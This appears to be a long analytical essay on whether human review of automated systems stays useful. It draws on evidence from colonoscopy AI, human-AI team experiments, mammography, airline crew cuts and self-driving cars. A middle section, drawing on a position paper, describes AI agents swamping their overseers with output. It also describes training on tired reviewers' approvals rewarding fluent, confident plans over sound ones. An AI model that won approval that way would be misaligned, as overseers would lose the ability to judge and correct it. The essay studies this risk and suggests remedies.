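Even if AI did cause the decline, a hospital wouldn't necessarily do better without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 8.1 percentage points more patients with AI switched on. If that gain and the decline are both measured correctly, a hospital using AI finds adenomas in more patients overall unless the software is off for more than about 57% of examinations. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that results in ordinary practice have been less impressive. Among 17,604 procedures in *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial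 intelligence on adenoma detection*, doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of patients with AI and 27.3% without, and AI did not improve detection of advanced adenomas. With a gain that small, the hospital would find adenomas in fewer patients than it would without AI if the software was off for more than about 27% of examinations.

When doctors lose skill, their hospital therefore has a reason to keep the software on all the time, which makes them even more dependent on it. They would then have trouble noticing if an update made the software miss a certain kind of growth.

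### When errors and detection fall together

If a better agent makes fewer errors and its reviewer catches a smaller share of them, both p and d fall in the break-even condition, p × d × L > c + k. In the earlier example of an agent that pays suppliers, where an error costs $50,000 and a review costs $5, the reviewer always caught 70% of errors. The hypothetical detection rates below instead fall as errors become rarer.

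| Agent's error rate | Share the reviewer catches | Review saves per payment | Saving if the reviewer still caught 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 70% | $35.00 | $35.00 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50% | $12.50 | $17.50 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 35% | $4.38 | $8.75 |
| 1 in 8,000 | 25% | $1.56 | $4.38 |

A reviewer who always caught 70% of errors would be worth paying until the error rate fell to about 1 in 7,000. If the share caught falls over time, the firm drops the reviewer before the error rate reaches 1 in 4,000. This decline moves the reviewer's removal forward by roughly one halving of the error rate. If agents improve quickly, that is a short time, and the firm would soon have dropped the reviewer anyway because few errors were left to catch.

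A firm can drop the reviewer and still let fewer errors through if its agent is accurate enough. In 100,000 payments, the original agent makes 100 errors and the reviewer misses 30 of them. The agent that errs once in 4,000 payments makes only 25 errors in total. Similarly, Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed a larger share of tools when tools were rare, but they missed only three tools in 1,000 pictures instead of 35.

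More errors get through if detection falls faster than the machine improves. If the agent's error rate halved to 1 in 2,000 and the reviewer's detection rate fell from 70% to 30%, 35 errors would get past the reviewer instead of 30. The calculation also treats all errors as equally expensive, but those that remain may be worse than average. For instance, an agent might accept a forged change of bank details and then pay the same thief every week.

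### When a person and a machine do better together

A reviewer can also reject good decisions. Let a be the share of the machine's decisions that are right, d the share of its wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right decisions that the reviewer spoils. Together, they are right in this share of cases:

a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × d

The reviewer improves on the machine only if

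(1 − a) × d > a × f

Suppose a reviewer corrects 70% of a machine's wrong decisions and spoils 2% of its right ones. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the reviewer raises accuracy to 95.2%, but if it is right 98% of the time, the reviewer lowers accuracy to 97.4%. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but the more accurate machine leaves far fewer wrong decisions to correct and more right ones to spoil.

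A firm may want a human reviewer who makes more mistakes than the machine if those mistakes cost much less than the errors the reviewer catches. For example, wrongly stopping a valid payment might only delay it by a day, while missing an error might lose $50,000. The firm would have less reason to want such a reviewer if both kinds of mistake cost about the same.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better.

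People can often tell when to overrule an AI if they know the subject well, but otherwise they may overrule it at the wrong times. In one of the experiments, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time and an AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, which used fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone.

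The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about how people work with current agents. Most also involved making decisions, and the few in which people and AI created something together, such as a piece of writing, had better results. Still, the comparison implies that a reviewer needs some advantage over the machine, and that this advantage may disappear as the machine improves.

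#### The chess teams

Chess is the best-known example. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both sides could consult a computer. In 2005, an online tournament admitted any combination of people and machines, and two American amateurs using three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their method of choosing which program to trust in each kind of position. In 2014, teams that included people could still beat programs playing alone. Programs have since become so strong that a person can add very little. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over a move, nearly all games at the top level now end in draws.

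The partnership between human players and chess programs was useful for less than two decades after Deep Blue's victory. But a chess program can get all the information it needs from the board. A clerk may know that a supplier phoned yesterday about a change of address, or that a customer is in hospital, and an agent without that information can't make up for it by calculating better. Such knowledge could keep human reviewers useful for longer than chess players were, until the firm gives the agent the same information.

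#### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening offers stronger evidence that people and AI can work well together. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* the full results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In the other group, AI software scored the X-rays for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the X-rays, and two read those with the highest scores.

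Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the trial's ordinary screening group, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, AI had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial did not test AI alone, so it can't show whether adding radiologists made the results better or worse than the software's alone. It does show that software can replace the second of two radiologists for most women. The result is also compatible with the automation bias that Dratsch and colleagues found, because radiologists who often follow wrong advice can still gain from software that is usually right.

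The way the work was organised may also have helped. The software directed more human attention to the X-rays most likely to show cancer, so cancer was less rare among the X-rays that radiologists double-read. By contrast, an agent that asks for approval of every routine payment uses up its reviewer's attention on cases that are almost all fine.

### How agents can weaken their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers design AI agents in ways that make supervision worse. The user of an agent is often also its overseer, and has to get a job done while judging whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission. Pilots, drivers of partly automated cars and programmers who use coding agents face similar strain. Mitchell and colleagues also think that supervising an agent weakens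 the judgement needed to supervise it.

Developers train AI systems partly on signs of human approval, which could make poor supervision worse. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because it is fluent and confident. If the developer counts that approval as success, training will favour fluent and confident plans over sound ones, making later reviewers' jobs even harder. A developer could weaken this feedback loop by checking a sample of approvals against what actually happened before training on them.

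*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new experiments. Much of its evidence comes from older forms of automation, studies of chatbots, and people's own accounts of how tedious it is to supervise coding agents. It presents the feedback loop as a possibility. It also considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent needs approval to act partway through a plan that the person must keep in mind. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, and programmers have had only a few years to try.

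#### Remedies and the evidence for them

Some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues collect change how a reviewer approves an agent's actions. The reviewer might have to record an opinion before seeing the agent's, or name the assumption an approval depends on. Other remedies reduce the number of approvals, by setting limits within which the agent may act freely or by grouping related actions so that a person can judge them together. Employers could also schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding reviewers for the number of cases they clear.

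In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. People followed wrong advice less often if they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than if they received it straight away with an explanation. Even then, they followed it fairly often, and they liked the most effective designs least. Firms that compete for users therefore have a reason to avoid such designs.

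Practice at the task itself also seems to help. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants who took back an automated monitoring task for ten minutes were better at noticing the automation's failures afterwards. Bainbridge had already suggested giving plant operators a short period of manual control in every shift.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest testing reviewers with planted errors. Airports already do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Planting errors makes them less rare, which should help people spot the real ones. But Bainbridge thought that making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert would be a mistake, because the operator would stop trusting it. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made results worse because people still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the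 computer. Airports avoid much of this problem by telling the screener immediately that the weapon wasn't real. A firm could do the same, but the planted errors would have to resemble the agent's real ones, which people may not have seen yet.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. A reviewer judged on time spent per case can leave the case open while doing something else.

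Nobody has shown that these remedies keep detection high for months among people who supervise AI agents, and they cost money. In the supplier example, suppose better-designed review costs $7 per payment instead of $5 and restores the detection rate to 70%. At an error rate of 1 in 4,000, review would save $8.75 per payment, so the firm would keep a reviewer it would otherwise have dropped. At 1 in 8,000, review would save only $4.38, so the firm would still drop the reviewer.

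### Remove the person, redesign the job or automate less

Enthusiasts of automation cite poor human supervision as a reason to stop paying reviewers who catch few errors, while critics cite it as a reason not to trust the machine in the first place. The experiments can't settle this disagreement because they mostly measure how people perform, and the right response also depends on how much harm a failure would do and what the alternatives are.

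Removing the reviewer makes sense if errors are cheap or reversible and better review would cost more than it saved. A shop that loses $50 on an occasional wrong refund has little reason to redesign a clerk's job. It can instead cap refund amounts and check a sample each month. The shop may even be safer without a reviewer who approves everything, because managers who believe someone is checking may not set a cap.

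Redesigning the job is the better response if errors have serious consequences and the reviewer has an advantage over the agent, such as extra information or a different pattern of mistakes. The firm then needs to give the reviewer fewer, well-chosen cases and enough time to examine them. The Swedish trial did something like this. At least one radiologist read every woman's images, and the software helped decide whose images needed a second reading.

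The case for less automation is strongest when a failure would do serious harm, a person couldn't correct it in time, and nobody can make the machine stop safely by itself. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. For failures that take only seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge said they should not build the process. In most office work, failures are easier to contain. An agent that pays suppliers can freeze a suspicious payment overnight at little cost, so the firm doesn't need a person who can react within seconds. If the agent can't tell which payments are suspicious, the firm could still have it prepare the evidence for a person to make each decision, provided that the person makes fewer costly mistakes than the agent.

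A firm can learn much of what it needs to know about human review by running the agent with and without a reviewer on cases whose right answers it already knows. It can then count the errors the reviewer catches and the correct decisions the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The test has to last long enough for the reviewer to get bored. Even then, the firm will learn little about an error that happens once in a million payments, since the reviewer may never see one. If a single such error could ruin the firm, a hard limit on what the agent can spend is likely to protect it better than a reviewer.

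## Automated flight with two pilots still aboard

Airline pilots spend much of a long flight watching an autopilot that seldom fails. It steers, holds the altitude and follows the route, and on many planes it can also land. During the cruise, the crew are humans on the loop. Every large airliner still carries at least two pilots because the law requires them, so commercial flight is a good test of whether rules can keep people in a job that machines mostly do.

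### From five people to two

The rules did not protect every cockpit job. In the 1950s, a large airliner typically carried a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. According to *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, by Matessa, Strybel and colleagues, better radios removed the need for the radio operator. Inertial navigation, which works out a plane's position from its own movements, replaced the navigator, and more reliable engines and better monitoring displays replaced the flight engineer. The two pilots took over what remained of these jobs. *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (2022) dates the three departures to the 1950s, 1970s and 1980s.

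Pilots' unions fought hardest over the flight engineer. From 1948, American rules required one on any airliner with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a test of whether the crew could manage the workload, and approved the new DC-9 for two pilots. United Airlines received its first Boeing 737, also designed for two pilots, in 1968. Union resistance forced it to fly the 737 with a crew of three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

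In 1980 the FAA approved a new version of the DC-9 for two pilots, and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected. An agreement averted a walkout in March 1981, and President Reagan then appointed a three-member task force to settle the question, as The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) reported. The union argued that a third person eased the pilots' workload at busy times and gave them another pair of eyes. Manufacturers and airlines replied that a third person with little to do could distract the other two.

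McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, compared 230 accidents involving American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Planes with three crew members had 6.28 accidents per million departures and planes with two had 2.86, but turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s explained most of the gap. For accidents in which investigators had named the crew as a cause or factor, the rates were 1.73 and 1.46, too close to distinguish. Some evidence favoured the union. When three-person crews reported near misses they had noticed in time to avoid, the third person had seen the other plane first in 37% of cases. But the task force unanimously concluded that safety did not justify a third crew member in the new DC-9 or the coming Boeing 757 and 767.

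By then, two-pilot jets had made more than 19 million departures in the United States. The task force could compare two crew sizes that airlines were already using. Nobody can make that comparison today for large airliners with one pilot.

### One pilot flying and one asleep

American rules still require at least two pilots on airliners, and EU rules require two on every commercial jet. Several manufacturers want to change this. An Airbus training executive quoted by Werfelman (2018) said a single pilot was probably the "next logical step". Boeing has made test flights in which software made some of the pilot's decisions, and Embraer said it would offer single-pilot capability by 2025. No large passenger airliner yet flies with one pilot.

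Under the more modest proposal, for long flights, both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. During the cruise, one would sleep for up to two and a half hours while the other flew alone with the autopilot on. EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, began studying the idea after manufacturers approached it.

*Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), from the British aerospace research body ATI, gives cost as the original motive for cutting the crew to one. *Single-pilot airline operations* (Harris, 2023) puts pilots at almost 7% of an airline's operating costs and cites estimates that removing one from a flight would save 2% to 4% of the total. If a flight costs the airline $200 per passenger, that saves $4 to $8 per passenger. The world's airlines made an average profit of $7.69 per passenger in 2017, so the first airline allowed to fly with one pilot could raise its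 profit by half or more, until its rivals did the same and fares fell.

Support from the ground would offset some of the saving. If every plane with one pilot aboard needed its own pilot on the ground, the airline would save no labour. If one ground pilot could support five such planes, the number of pilots per flight would fall from 2 to 1.2.

The cruise proposal would save less. Matessa and colleagues estimate that a long flight that now carries two full crews could use three pilots instead of four, which would cut its pilot costs by 25%. If pilots make up 7% of the cost of such flights too, the saving would be less than 2% of the total cost.

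Even that may be optimistic. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) studied the cruise proposal for EASA in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. In their economic chapter, they give no figure for savings and expect no benefit unless regulators also extend pilots' permitted working hours. They found no sign of such an extension. Under the present limits, an airline would pay for new equipment, procedures and training and still need as many pilots. Manufacturers presumably expect the limits to change, since airlines would otherwise seem to have little reason to buy the equipment.

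### The EASA experiments

Rutten and colleagues drew on two simulator experiments. In the first, one pilot in each crew flew an Airbus A320 simulator alone while the other rested. Eighty percent of the crews reported high fatigue during that period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable or lower and said they were bored.

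The researchers also looked at sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. Earlier research suggests it can last up to 35 minutes, but they found no effect on the crews' performance, who handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. However, few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. Crews did say they found it hard to work as a team again after an interruption.

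The second experiment used an Airbus A350 simulator to test how a lone pilot would handle failures and emergencies. One pilot made a mistake in choosing where to divert with a sick passenger, and the crew corrected it only when the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. This was a single case, but almost all the participants worried about losing this kind of cross-checking, and Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could fully replace it.

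Other difficulties were more basic. If a plane suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have as little as 15 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask. A pilot flying alone also can't leave to use the toilet, and pilots average only a little over two hours between toilet breaks.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently show that the proposal was as safe as flying with two pilots in the cockpit. They did not find that it was more dangerous. Manufacturers had told them that new systems would monitor the lone pilot and help the other one catch up after waking, but withheld the details, so the researchers couldn't estimate how well these systems would work. A manufacturer could reopen the question by supplying those details.

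The two pilots in a cockpit aren't always both alert, either. EU guidance already lets one rest for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. In a survey of some 7,200 pilots by the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, more than three-quarters reported "microsleeps", according to Daleo (2026), in *Survey*. Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond. Still, both sides can cite the result, since better rest is one of the proposal's claimed benefits and a lone pilot who falls asleep has nobody alongside to notice.

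### Air France 447 and the 737 MAX

A plane with a full crew can still crash if the handover between the autopilot and the pilots goes badly. On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and neither recognised what had happened. The captain returned from a rest break about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The plane crashed less than three minutes later, before he could work out the problem, killing all 228 people aboard.

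The flight had three pilots, one more than the minimum, but this did not solve the out-of-the-loop problem. The captain's return shows how little a rested colleague may be able to do in the middle of an emergency. Under the cruise proposal, only one pilot would have been at the controls. But the accident also supports the case for better automation. The airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute, and a system able to hold the plane steady for that long might have saved it.

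Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that automatically pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crews lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

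Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, but before the first crash it had not told them that MCAS existed. It also had a commercial reason to play down the change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if pilots of older 737s needed simulator training to fly the new model. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same plane and landed safely, with help from an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit.

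A firm that keeps a person in charge of an AI agent could repeat Boeing's mistake, because the person can override only what they know about and can switch off in time. Boeing's fix improved both the training and the software. MCAS now compares two sensors, and pilots can always overpower it.

### Flying with one pilot or none

The law has been less strict for some smaller planes. From 1984, the FAA allowed single pilots to fly some Cessna Citation business jets certified for two pilots. According to Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption For Cessna Citation 500*, the agency ended these exemptions in September 2026, affecting roughly 1,250 aircraft.

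The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) bases the decision on problems with the exemptions rather than a general objection to flying alone. The agency had found widespread breaches of the conditions, including incomplete records and falsified checks of pilots' skills. It had granted the exemptions to training companies, which had no further contact with the pilots they approved. Over 18 years, the Citations flown under the exemptions had about twice the accident rate of other Citations flown by one pilot. Those other models are certified under the rules for smaller planes and may still fly with one pilot if they have the right equipment.

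AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, later said single-pilot flights under the exemptions had more than twice the accident record of flights with two pilots. That would be better evidence for a second pilot than the comparison in the notice. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that trade groups have asked the agency to release its data. The notice does show that permission to operate with fewer people can remain in force after its conditions are no longer met if nobody keeps checking them.

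Meanwhile, automation has become better at replacing a pilot who can't fly. Garmin's emergency autoland, which the FAA first approved for a small plane in 2020, chooses an airport, tells air traffic control what it is doing, lands and stops the engine. It first landed a plane in a real emergency in December 2025, after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The two pilots aboard were conscious but let the system finish the landing.

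Cargo companies may be able to fly planes with nobody aboard. In a 12-minute test in November 2023, Reliable Robotics flew an unoccupied Cessna Caravan, a small cargo plane, while a pilot supervised from about 50 miles away.

### Why the number has stayed at two

The direct reason airlines still fly with two pilots is that the law allows nothing else. This is not a stable market equilibrium, because an airline might well gain by flying with fewer pilots if it were allowed to. Several things have helped the rule survive for more than forty years, but not all of them would protect the job of a person who supervises software.

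One advantage is that passengers hardly notice the cost of the second pilot. Everyone aboard a 150-seat plane shares that pilot's pay, while the $5 review in the refund example adds to the cost of a single refund. Human review has the same advantage when an agent makes a few very large payments, but not when it handles thousands of small ones.

The size of the possible loss matters more. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, give it as one of the main reasons EU rules are stricter for large planes than for small ones. They also cite 51 cases in the 1980s in which a pilot on a scheduled airline flight became incapacitated; in all 51, the other pilot regained control of the plane.

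A rough calculation shows how much that is worth. It assumes a crash costs $2.2 billion, with 150 lives valued at $14 million each and $100 million for the plane. According to figures that Matessa and colleagues cite, a pilot becomes incapacitated about once in 2.2 million flight hours. With one pilot aboard instead of two, the assumed rate is half that, or once in 4.4 million hours. If each case would otherwise end in a crash, the second pilot prevents $500 of losses per hour and costs perhaps $250. An autoland system that prevented nine out of ten of these crashes would reduce the $500 to $50. To cover the remaining $200 of their cost, the second pilot would have to prevent one more crash every 11 million flight hours by catching mistakes. The world's airlines fly several times that many hours each year.

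A second pilot who catches few errors can therefore still be worth the money. Harris cites a study in which observers on American flights found that crews caught and corrected only 18% of their deviations from procedure. Most of the rest did no harm, and nobody knows how many crashes the corrections prevented.

This reasoning also applies to an agent that controls part of a power grid or can move a bank's money, but not to most refunds. However, a faulty update could make thousands of agents repeat the same small mistake at once. The total loss might be large, and a person who reviews one action at a time could easily miss the pattern.

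Certification may be the second pilot's strongest protection, because it requires manufacturers to prove safety before airlines can gather experience. In 1981 the unions were arguing against evidence from millions of flights. Today the rule prevents airlines from collecting similar evidence about flying with one pilot, although cargo flights could eventually supply some. By contrast, a company can release most software agents without a regulator's permission, learn from its customers and change the product the next month. Certification would protect human reviewers only in fields such as medicine, where some products already need approval before sale.

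Unions have helped to defend the rule. The International Transport Workers' Federation has joined a campaign for at least two pilots at every stage of every flight, and its *Safety Starts With 2* calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation". Pilots have unusual power because they hold licences and can ground an airline by striking. Doctors have some of these advantages, but refund clerks have few. Even for pilots, history suggests that unions delay crew cuts more than they prevent them. Unions kept a third person in United's 737 cockpits for 13 years, but lost the argument when an official inquiry found that two-person crews were as safe.

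Passengers' trust is harder to judge because surveys ask different questions. In a poll cited in ALPA's *Maintain Pilot Staffing Levels*, 81% of people said they would not be comfortable on a plane with no pilot. But Harris cites another survey in which half of passengers said they would fly with one pilot, and earlier surveys in which the share willing to board a pilotless plane rose from about 10% in 2003 to 35% in 2015. Opinion could therefore shift once cargo planes had flown safely with smaller crews. Airlines still have to worry about it because passengers would soon hear that a cockpit had one pilot, whereas a shop that removes a clerk its customers never see risks losing much less business.

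## Driver assistance and cars without drivers

Several American states let companies run cars with nobody at the wheel, so driving shows what firms do when the law doesn't require a driver. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs the largest American fleet of driverless cars, and it gave up on driver assistance more than a decade ago. Carmakers have sold millions of cars that steer and brake by themselves while the driver watches. If assistance naturally grew into full autonomy, those carmakers, not Waymo, should now run most of the driverless cars.

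### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering association, published the industry's scale of driving automation in 2014.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches all the time |
| 3 | Drives in set conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
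| 4 | Drives in set conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives anywhere | Nothing |

The industry calls Level 2 "driver assistance", but the car acts by itself while a person watches, so the driver is a human on the loop. Level 4 is full autonomy within a limited area. The two levels pose different engineering problems, because a Level 2 system can disengage at any moment and leave the driver to take over, whereas a Level 4 system has to handle its own failures.

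### Why Google gave up highway assistance

Google first planned to sell a system for highways, to enter the market quickly. In the autumn of 2012 it lent Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. They had to merge by hand, settle into a lane and then switch the system on. Google told them to pay attention all the time, and they signed forms promising to. They also knew a camera was filming them.

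Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) recalls that the volunteers found their commute less tiring, and that one turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) reports that others napped, put on make-up or played with their phones. Business Insider's *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system* (2019) recounts that Google had warned the volunteers it would take the system away if they broke the rules. Google dropped the system within days of seeing someone asleep.

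The company also doubted that a distracted driver could take over in time. Waymo cites one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. At 65 mph, a car covers about 0.3 miles in 17 seconds.

This was an informal trial with no control group, and the account comes from a company explaining its strategy. But the volunteers stopped watching the road even though they had clear instructions, a camera on them and a reason to behave well in front of their employer. That fits the laboratory research on vigilance. Google could also afford to act on what it saw, because it had no cars to sell and a rich parent company. It didn't open driverless rides to the public until October 2020, eight years after the trial began, and few carmakers could have gone that long without a product.

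### Supervised driving in private cars

Most carmakers chose to sell driver assistance and try to keep drivers alert. China's industry ministry found Level 2 systems in 62.6% of new passenger cars sold there in the first seven months of 2025. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) does more than most systems because it can follow a route through city streets, but the driver has to watch and remains responsible. Tesla reported about 1.1 million active users at the end of 2025. A few months earlier, it had said that only about 12% of its cars had a paying user. The system costs $99 a month in the United States.

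The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, has found little sign that partial automation, which needs a person to back up the machine, prevents crashes. In 2024 it and its sister organisation reported on insurance claims and police records for Nissan and BMW models with and without the feature. Nissans with it crashed less, but this was also true on roads where drivers would seldom use it, so something else probably explained the difference. By contrast, the institute has found that automatic emergency braking, which backs up a person who is driving, roughly halves rear-end crashes.

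Records like these can't show whether the system was on during a crash, and people who pay for it may drive differently from those who don't. The Nissan and BMW systems were also much simpler than Tesla's current one. Tesla publishes far lower crash rates for miles driven with its software, but drivers choose when to use it and can switch it off when the road gets difficult.

The institute has also studied whether warnings keep drivers attentive. Fourteen people drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's older system, which gave them 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but didn't necessarily watch the road more. When the institute rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems in 2024, it judged 11 poor and only one acceptable.

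A manufacturer can also be held partly liable when the driver has promised to watch the road. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash in 2019, in which a driver using Autopilot had reached down for a dropped phone. The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla.

### Conditional automation

Level 3, or conditional automation, was supposed to free up drivers' time, which Level 2 doesn't do. Honda leased 100 such cars in Japan from 2021. Mercedes began selling its version, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in California and Nevada. BMW followed in Germany in 2024. Drive Pilot at first worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h (37 mph), which in practice meant traffic jams. The driver could watch a film but had to take over within about ten seconds of a request, or the car would stop.

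Mercedes left Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, out of its revised S-Class in early 2026, and BMW dropped its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series. Press reports attributed both decisions to weak demand and high costs. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, had shelved its Level 3 system for similar reasons. Mercedes and BMW have turned to better Level 2 systems, which work on many more roads.

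The price helps explain the weak demand. Drive Pilot cost American buyers $2,500 a year. A driver who spent 50 hours a year in slow motorway traffic would have paid $50 for each hour the system drove, and would still have had to stay awake. For the manufacturer, Level 3 has most of the costs of Level 4. The car has to handle everything that happens until the driver responds, and stop safely if the driver never does. The manufacturer may also have to pay for crashes that happen while the system is driving.

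Level 3 may return in a more useful form. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, and General Motors (GM) has announced one for 2028.

### Driverless taxis and trucks

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It carries passengers in 15 American cities. In February it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). By September it was giving about 357,000 a week in California alone, based on regulators' data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has at least 3,600 cars, with more than 2,100 of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles (relayed by Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). If cars elsewhere are equally busy, Waymo gives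 around 600,000 rides a week nationally.

Chinese companies operate on a similar scale. Baidu's service, Apollo Go, reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Pony.ai, a smaller rival, said the following month that its newest cars in Guangzhou earned enough to cover their running costs and depreciation.

Tesla is the best evidence that assistance can grow into autonomy, because it built its taxi service on the software it sells to drivers. The service began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front seat who could stop the car. By August 2026, the Austin fleet appeared to run without these monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Tesla's taxis had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor by late July and more than a million by September 3 (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

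*Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's taxis covered more miles in Austin than Waymo's in one week of October, though Waymo still drove seven times as far nationally. Tesla announced in December that its taxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that the total may include miles with a monitor aboard. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) puts Waymo's total above 300 million.

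Tesla sells driverless rides to passengers, but according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, its owners' cars still need a driver who watches. The same source says Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, now blames a hardware fault for limiting the computer in roughly 4 million older cars. Tesla may begin selling its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, by the end of 2026, but buyers won't yet be able to use it, according to Dow (2026) in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*.

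Driverless trucks have further to go. Aurora, an American developer, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat, though not to drive, because PACCAR, which made the trucks and had its own reputation to protect, asked it to. The regulator didn't require an observer, and Aurora said the truck didn't need one.

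#### How safe the driverless cars are

Waymo's safety record is much better documented than that of any supervised system. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities with rates for human drivers in the same areas (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025). They adjusted for the streets where Waymo's cars spent their time. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Waymo later reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes and about 80% fewer injury crashes of any kind over 127 million miles.

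An insurance study found a similar result. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles, which avoided relying on police reports. Waymo's cars had two injury claims, compared with the 26 expected from human drivers.

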